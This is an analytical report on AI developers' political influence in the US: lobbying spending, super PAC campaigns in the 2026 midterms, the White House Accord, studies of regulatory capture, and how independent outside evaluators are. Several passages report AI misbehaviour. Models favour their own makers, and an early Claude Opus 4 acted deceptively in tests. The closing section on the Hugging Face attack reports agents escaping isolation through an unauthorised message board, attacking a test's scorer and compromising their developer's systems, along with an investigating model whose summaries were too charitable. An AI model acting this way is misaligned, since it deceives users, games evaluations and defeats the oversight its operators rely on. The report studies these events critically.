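Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted something different from Amodei therefore has some support, though the timing weakens it. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, but the draft tightly restricted the government's power to stop a model. Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn the ideas in that essay into law. Amodei did not ask for government power to stop training and releases until 30 November, after the draft had leaked, so Anthropic may have changed its position in between. If it has, its next draft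 should be considerably stricter.

### Google and Meta

In March 2025, Google asked the White House to preempt what it called a chaotic patchwork of state rules on frontier AI. In May 2026, CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Meta has paid for election campaigns against state regulation, and the super PAC Leading the Future has campaigned for a single national framework (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

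All four companies therefore want a national standard, but they differ on what Congress should have to do before it overrides state laws. Anthropic has publicly set the most demanding conditions, and OpenAI has set some. Google and Meta, partly through CCIA, have emphasized uniformity more than how strict the uniform rule should be. A trade association's position is an imperfect guide to what each member wants, because members can disagree with it or let it make requests they would rather not make themselves.

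### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, the day it endorsed the California bills, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. OpenAI's June blueprint had already said that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked for compulsory evaluations and audits, so this was a smaller change than the reversal NDTV called it. OpenAI took a bigger step six days later, when Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. Before then, it had asked for a federal requirement for outside assessments in its own proposals but had not backed one in a bill before Congress, though CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that it had never supported such a requirement.

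The December deadline could reflect concern about safety or a desire for preemption. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company worried about safety would want a law quickly. A company that wanted preemption would also be in a hurry, because Republicans controlled the outgoing Congress, while Democrats, who have mostly resisted overriding state safety laws, will control the next House. OpenAI would show its priorities more clearly by supporting or opposing the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would give the country audits but wouldn't give OpenAI a single set of rules.

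### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
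- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for the audits, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. All the companies except xAI had already promised outside testing to the Biden administration in 2023, so for most of them the board committee is probably the most original part.

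OpenAI and Anthropic could sign the accord without contradicting themselves. Lehane had written that voluntary standards should complement compulsory ones, and an auditor hired under the accord could later do the same work under a statute. But opponents of legislation can now argue that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

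In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). Its members met the companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

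A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. But if it told customers it was complying, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive. The agency is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

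## How much do lobbying and election money change policy?

When lawmakers do what an AI developer asks, the resulting law looks the same whether the developer persuaded them or they already agreed. Researchers have therefore mostly studied what they can observe, such as who speaks to officials, what they say and how much they spend.

### Interviews, news reports, comments and hearings

Wei and colleagues gave the experts they interviewed a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. After agenda-setting and advocacy, the most common answers were influence over academic research (ten of the 17 interviews), control of information (nine), the industry's status (seven), and its influence on the media (seven).

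Interviews can reveal private conversations that leave no public record. But these numbers count the experts who had noticed each method and don't measure how well it works. The table may have prompted some answers, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew, so the counts aren't a reliable guide to what experts in general think. Most of the experts saw plenty of influence but didn't conclude that it amounted to capture.

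In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from earlier research and media reports, then searched for them in 100 news articles. The articles were published between 2023 and 2025, around the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances of these patterns. The most common were claims that regulation is red tape or stifles innovation, and violations or contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

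That is about two and a half instances per article, but it is hard to tell whether this is a lot without a similar count for another industry or a quieter period. Journalists are especially likely to write about lobbying during a major negotiation. A claim that regulation stifles innovation also counts as an instance whether or not any official believed it. The EU heard this argument many times and still passed the AI Act, though with lighter duties for general-purpose models than some legislators had wanted.

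The public comments that US agencies invite before they make a rule are easier to study systematically. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match, a problem known as information capture. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. Removing very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments they had labelled by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on format.

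Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone.

Companies may still get more of what they want even if agencies cite their comments less often. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies apparently often cite a comment to show a court that they considered it. Companies that can meet officials in private also have less need for citations. The comparison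 leaves out most ordinary people, because individuals sent about 80% of the comments that were too short to include.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She looked for recurring ideas about what AI is and how the government should treat it. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They used these ideas to argue for particular kinds of regulation and presented the alternatives as anything from unworkable to anti-American.

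This is good evidence that the industry had an excellent chance to influence how senators understood AI, but not of what the senators concluded. In the first of these hearings, Altman asked Congress to create a licensing agency, and Congress never did. The industry may have been more successful at discouraging laws it disliked, but a transcript can't show which bills a senator would have written after hearing different witnesses.

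### What the lobbying disclosures show

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table gives the 2026 figures for three developers, in millions of dollars.

| Developer | January–March | April–June | July–September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 |

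The figures in the first two columns come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) for Meta and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) for the other two companies. Google spent about $3.6 million in the second quarter, more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

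Anthropic's lobbying spending has risen quickly. It first reached $1 million in a quarter in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and had doubled a year later. This is still very little for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

The totals for the whole industry are larger. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts $41.8 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026. Fortune (2026) found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related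 work in 2025.

Even the simplest of these figures can be hard to establish. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a different accounting method. That would make Nvidia hard to compare with the other two, but it doesn't explain why adding up the same filings would give different totals. The lower figure is safer because anyone can check it against the filings.

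The disclosures also list the subjects each company lobbied on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, Anthropic's included export controls, children's online safety and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included copyright, oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for companies that share information. OpenAI's policy chief has said the company does not need an antitrust waiver for its safety talks with rivals, but the disclosure doesn't show what OpenAI asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that listing a subject does not show whether a company supported or opposed a provision, and that spending does not prove any public decision changed.

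Some commentators infer influence when policies match what the biggest spenders wanted, but a match doesn't show how much the spending mattered. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* points out that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation of AI, and that Trump issued an order in December 2025 to limit state AI laws. The companies may well have helped persuade him. But in July, the Senate had almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on those laws, even though much of the industry wanted relief from them. The industry wanted the same thing both times and had roughly the same lobbyists, so something else must have mattered a great deal, such as who was making the decision.

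### What AI models tell users about their makers

Developers may also influence opinion through their products. For example, a voter or a congressional aide might ask a chatbot about a scandal at the company that developed it.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models treat the companies that made them more leniently than other companies. In a preregistered study, they had 21 models, three from each of seven companies, discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies in response to 25 different prompts. They then scored how favourable each answer was to the company involved. A mild answer doesn't prove bias, because some scandals are minor. But each model discussed stories about every company, so Finke and Casper could check whether a company's models were unusually favourable to that company.

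They found strong evidence of this for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The probability of getting such strong results by chance was below 1 in 100,000, but the bias wasn't necessarily large. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (a model always defends its maker and always condemns everybody else), xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper think such a score understates the problem, because a model anywhere near 1 would be too obviously biased to use.

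One prompt asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. When DeepSeek's V4 Pro read an article about OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly taken its data, it answered no and brought up the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. That answer is defensible, and Finke and Casper chose it because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek. They also can't tell whether developers trained their models to respond this way deliberately, did so by accident, or had no direct role. A Google model helped select the stories, which is a small weakness because the study found no bias at Google.

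The test shows that some models give slanted answers, but not that those answers changed anyone's mind. The slant could still matter for policy if many officials rely on the same few models, because officials using the same model would get similarly slanted answers.

### Why none of these studies shows that a law changed

To show that a developer changed a law, a researcher needs a good estimate of what would have happened without the developer, and none of these studies provides one. They measure what experts noticed, journalists reported, commenters cited, witnesses argued and companies spent, and how models answered. All of these come before a legislature's decision.

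Adding a record of which bills passed would not be enough, because companies choose which bills to fight. Suppose a developer lobbies against ten bills that seriously threaten it, reducing each bill's chance of passing from 60% to 40%. It ignores ten other bills that each have a 10% chance. On average, four of the bills it fought and one of the bills it ignored will pass. A careless researcher could conclude that lobbying against a bill helps it to pass, even though the lobbying stopped two bills on average.

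The best evidence of influence comes from cases where a company asked for a specific change and legislators soon made it. For example, within weeks of Anthropic requesting changes to California's SB 1047, legislators made many of them. Other critics may have wanted the same changes, but the timing and detail make it likely that Anthropic had some effect. But this is only one bill, and the governor vetoed it.

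### Who paid for the two super PAC networks

Election spending seems easier to evaluate because every race has a winner. In the 2026 midterms, two networks of super PACs spent heavily on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave it $25 million. The donors gave to other political groups too, so their totals for the whole election are higher.

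*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, which wants stricter safeguards. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of the money go towards elections. That condition may matter less than it seems. If the nonprofit had planned to spend $5 million of its general funds on policy research and Anthropic pays for the research instead, it has that $5 million for other purposes.

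Both networks have separate arms for Republicans and Democrats. Sledge compares them to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that built a huge fund to reward friendly candidates and punish unfriendly ones. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

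Brockman's donations came from him, not from OpenAI, which by then supported several of the state laws that Leading the Future wanted Congress to override. OpenAI's employees still objected strongly, and he cancelled a second donation of $25 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, also distanced himself from it. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

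### What a win rate leaves out

NDTV Profit reported that at least 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported had won (85%), with two of the races not yet called. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59%).

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its win rate doesn't show that it was more effective. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help and eight who each have a 50% chance. About 42 of the 48 would win without the group. If 41 win, the group has an 85% win rate, but there is no sign that its money did anything.

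If another group supported 17 candidates who each had a 40% chance of winning without its help, about seven would be expected to win anyway. If ten won, the group may have added three members of Congress, even though its win rate was only 59%. The extra wins could also be luck, since ten or more of the 17 would win about 9% of the time even if the money had no effect. And if each candidate's chance had been 60% without the group's help, ten wins would be no better than expected. These chances are invented, but any estimate of the real networks' effect would need similar figures for the candidates they supported.

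Leading the Future avoided most of the close races. Sledge calculated from federal election records and independent race ratings that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Stan puts Leading the Future's general election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. A donation to someone who is certain to win can't affect the result, but it may make the winner more willing to take the donor's calls.

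The win rates also leave out money spent against candidates. Leading the Future's biggest campaign of the year was against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. He lost, but the win rate for the group's 48 candidates doesn't include that result unless the group also supported his opponent.

Candidates' party may explain the results better than support from either network. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links some of their victories to anger over data centres. In the closest races, most Republicans lost whether they had help from Leading the Future or its opponents. Public First's wins may therefore partly reflect which Democrats it backed in a good year for the party.

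The published spending totals differ because they cover different things. Leading the Future's $54 million and the $63 million that Public First says it spent add up to at least $117 million. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs, but only for House and Senate seats. The difference probably includes state races, transfers to other groups, general advertising and running costs. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

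### Alex Bores and the 12th District

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a total of $23.1 million, but Sledge found only $21.3 million in federal election records. If Leading the Future's figure is right, about $13.2 million of the recorded spending came from Public First. The missing $1.8 million may be spending by allies, or costs that Public First assigned to the race but did not have to report as spending on it. On either count, much more AI money was spent for Bores than against him.

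Bores still lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim that it defeated the author of a state AI law, and it may have, but there was no similar primary without the money to compare with this one. Super PACs also tend to spend most where they expect a close result, so Bores's loss despite Public First's larger contribution does not mean that its advertisements were useless. He might have lost by more without them.

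Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not send an opponent of AI regulation to Congress. If Leading the Future gained anything, it was probably by warning other legislators. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth, who leads the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, thinks the network wanted to intimidate them into avoiding AI safety altogether. Such a warning could be worth $8 million if dozens of lawmakers took it seriously, even if the money didn't change the result in New York.

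It isn't clear that they did. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. The spending also provoked the protests at OpenAI that led the network to lose Brockman's second donation, which was three times what it had spent on the race. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear AI money.

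Money had the best chance of changing results in the primaries, where fewer people vote and voters can't simply choose by party. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, an incumbent Democratic representative from North Carolina, against a challenger from the left. NDTV Profit describes her victory as narrow, although Miller and colleagues write that she won easily. If it was narrow, this is one of the likeliest cases in which an AI super PAC decided a seat. But Foushee was already interested in AI policy, so the money would have preserved a vote for regulation in Congress rather than added one.

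### South Carolina's Senate race

Leading the Future and its allies spent more on a race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. They supported the Republican senator Darline Graham against the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

News outlets disagree about how much the network spent:

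- NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million.
- Stan gives $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future.
- Miller and colleagues also give $4.8 million, but attribute it to Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network.
- The Daily Caller News Foundation reports more than $2 million from American Mission, the network's Republican arm.

Of the last three figures, $4.8 million is the best estimate. UA.News explains that American Mission and Building the Future spent that amount between them, so the $2 million is American Mission's share, and Miller and colleagues seem to have credited the full $4.8 million to one group. The $4.1 million figure may come from an earlier count or leave out some of Building the Future's spending.

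The $4.8 million was not enough to save Graham, but it may still have helped her. She might have received 45% of the vote without it. Building the Future also entered the race in the final weeks, when she was already in trouble, and a group that tries to rescue weak candidates will lose more often than one that supports strong ones. This makes the group look less effective than it is, which is the opposite of the problem with safe seats.

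The association with AI could even have hurt Andrews. She had made data centres part of her campaign, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night. But the country was swinging to the Democrats anyway, and Republicans with far more help lost too. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race, according to Miller and colleagues.

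Leading the Future also spent smaller sums supporting two Republicans who lost, with about $590,000 going to support Aaron Flint in Montana and more than $500,000 to support Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI companies, campaigned against Flint, so his defeat, like Bores's, followed heavy spending on both sides.

### Do the winners do what their donors want?

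Helping to elect a candidate does not guarantee a super PAC the policy it wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported the kind of state AI regulation that the super PAC's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the network's position and stresses the need to preserve innovation.

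Public First backed some candidates whose records already made their views clear. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, will both enter the House and would presumably support AI regulation whoever had paid for their advertisements. Public First's money may have affected who got elected, but it probably didn't change what they believe.

A better test would compare how members vote on AI bills in the next Congress. Researchers could match each member who had a network's support with one who did not, from the same party, in a similar district and with similar earlier statements about AI. If the supported members consistently voted more often as the network wanted, that would suggest the support had influenced some votes. It wouldn't prove it, because the networks may know things about candidates' private views that researchers don't.

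Leading the Future may not need many loyal members of Congress. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes, so 41 senators are enough to block it. But the network also wants a federal law, because states can keep regulating AI until one stops them. A deadlock in Congress would protect its donors from new federal rules but leave in place the state laws they dislike. Just over two weeks after the election, Representative Trahan said the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in force, the opposite of what Leading the Future had campaigned for.

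## Are outside groups independent enough to check developers?

While Congress debates a safety law for frontier models, people outside government do much of the work of checking developers, including charities, testing groups, reporters and former employees. Their powers vary widely, but most can see inside a developer only if someone there lets them, and many rely on the industry for money, computing power or jobs.

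| What the group can do | Examples | Access it needs | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Open Philanthropy, OpenAI Foundation | Enough information to choose grants well | Its donors or investments |
| Advise | Partnership on AI, Frontier Model Forum | Meetings with developers' staff | Members' money and cooperation |
| Test | METR, Apollo Research, the UK and US government institutes | Models, internal data and interviews | Developers' permission, plus donations, fees or a public budget |
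| Publicise | Journalists, campaign groups, whistleblowers | Documents and inside sources | Readers, donors and people willing to risk their jobs |
| Sue | Donors, shareholders, consumers | Evidence and a legal right to sue | Money for lawyers, and meeting the deadlines |
| Compel | Attorneys general, regulators | Legal power to demand documents | Elected officials, budgets and expert staff |

### Funders and industry bodies

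In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the money.

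Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis co-founded Anthropic, and went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Anyone looking for an outsider's opinion of either company would want someone with fewer connections, though these ties don't show that he was too gentle with OpenAI.

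A grant also gives its funder less influence as the company grows. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 was more than 30 times what Open Philanthropy had promised. After that, a threat to withhold $10 million a year would have put little pressure on the company.

Industry bodies have a different weakness because they need their member companies to stay. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and invited academics and civil society groups to work with them on good practice. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, writing that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. The Partnership could publish recommendations, but companies faced no penalty for ignoring them.

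The Frontier Model Forum is more plainly an industry group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It can bring together technical knowledge that only developers have, and it helped pay for the biology trial with 153 novices. But because its members are the largest developers, it is unlikely to punish one of them.

The OpenAI Foundation may become a bigger influence than any of these. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. That December it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits, an average of about $195,000. The recipients could spend the money as they liked, and most do not work on AI policy. Still, most of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so a charity that hopes for a second grant has a reason to avoid criticizing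 OpenAI.

### How money influences people whom nobody instructs

A funder can shift the balance of opinion in a field without asking anyone to change their mind, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a developer funds 100 researchers, half of them critical of it and half friendly, then renews every friendly researcher's grant but only half of the critics'. After one round, critics make up 25 of the remaining 75, or a third. After a second round at the same rates, they make up only a fifth.

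Computing resources work in a similar way. A university group that studies frontier models may need free credits, early access or permission to run tests that would normally get a user banned. If it expects to ask again next year, it may choose a topic that the developer will like, without leaving evidence such as a rejected paper or an angry email.

The people best able to evaluate a frontier model are often the people its developer would most like to hire, at several times a nonprofit's salary. Evaluators may therefore worry about the developer's opinion of them even if they have never applied for a job there. This conflict of interest is harder to deal with than one created by a grant, because a researcher can refuse a grant but can't easily stop being a potential hire.

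Financial ties between academics and the industry are common. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Just over half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, and the share was similar among professors who worked on AI ethics. The study did not measure whether these ties changed anyone's conclusions.

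There is better evidence from medicine that sponsorship affects conclusions. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device research, Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely than other studies to have favourable conclusions. The effect could be smaller or larger in AI evaluation, but drug trials at least have registers and standard methods, which make it harder for a sponsor to hide an unwelcome result.

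### What the testers depend on

METR, the California nonprofit that has examined Anthropic and OpenAI most closely, tries to stay independent by refusing payment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund it. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that the group does accept free access and tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Tokens are much less corrupting than cash because they can't cover expenses such as rent. But METR needs access to do its work, and each company decides whether to grant it.

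METR has still criticised developers that give it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards and gave it more access, which is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer bluntly and still be invited back.

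Developers have usually controlled what METR could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer provided its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and information about how its staff used AI. METR first wrote private reports, and the developers then approved which non-public information it could disclose. The public still learned more than it would have otherwise.

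In May 2025, Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive their users, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how often the model behaved deceptively in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published this advice in its own report on the model and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. Although Anthropic disclosed the advice, it alone decided whether to release the model.

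The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, don't need donations or developers' money. They can also hire people with security clearance and compare a model's abilities with classified information about real threats. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements, as METR does. Both also answer to politicians, so even an institute that developers can't pressure may neglect a risk because a minister has lost interest in it. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name, and the Trump administration told CAISI to concentrate on national security and competitiveness.

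### OpenAI's subpoenas

Campaign groups can criticise a developer without its permission because they can work from public documents. The Future of Life Institute's safety index and Not For Private Gain's letters to the attorneys general both started from such documents. But most campaign groups are small, and in 2025 several found that attracting a large company's attention can be expensive.

While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a group with about three full-time staff that had campaigned for the California bill SB 53. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators, students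 and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while it was fighting the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and others about OpenAI's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to get involved in the case by filing a brief that supported part of Musk's argument. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was behind the criticism. Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit and that deputies often deliver them. Calvin and Johnston said Musk did not fund their groups.

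OpenAI had some reason to ask about the groups' funding, because Musk owned a competitor and had given one of them, the Future of Life Institute, $10 million in 2015. A list of donors would have answered that question. Calvin's complaint is stronger about the messages to legislators on SB 53, which had much less to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

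Whatever the motive, a subpoena burdens a three-person group far more than it burdens OpenAI. If answering one takes two of them a month, the group loses two-thirds of its work for that month. Legislators who once wrote to it freely may also stop. A company can cause this disruption even if it wins nothing in court.

### Reporters and whistleblowers

Employees often know things that no outside tester would think to ask about. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise.

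The reporting got OpenAI to stop threatening former staff in about a week, faster than any statute or audit has changed a developer's behaviour. It worked because the reporter had documents, and because the threats were easy for readers to understand and for OpenAI to stop. A flaw in how a company trains its models would be much harder to explain, and the documents would probably be trade secrets.

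Whistleblowers have more to lose than other critics because their jobs depend on the company they are reporting. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but competitors may still refuse to hire people they regard as disloyal.

### Three accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

The hardest case for outside groups so far was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

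They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggested that they were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not steal the answers.

OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on this investigation. It had also disclosed in a conference talk that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance and did not check the claims in the report or the talk. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) is a summary published for Redwood by one of the three investigators,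 so it is not another independent check. An outsider has therefore examined the attack itself, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened before and after it.

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 records of individual agents' work. They noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. In total, they got six days on site, about 1,300 records and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. METR thinks the agents in those records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits. OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators return, so it deserves some credit for the more thorough report.

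The investigators also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, including for its own researchers. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but not search for it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI and METR also agreed in advance on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The added question was fair, because the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. But it was also convenient for OpenAI, because the answer shifts some of the blame to the test.

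The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would work. A regulator would probably care most about these questions. By METR's own standard, the agreed work was only the first part of an investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had recently argued that a full investigation should look for root causes and assess the developer's countermeasures, which could take weeks or months.

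The investigators also relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because there was too much material for them to read themselves. Many of the 1,300 records ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, one person reading full-time would need about 160 years to finish them all. The same model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught it making errors and writing summaries that were too charitable to the agents. They did not notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. An investigator with complete legal independence would also have had too much to read, but could have insisted on using another company's model.

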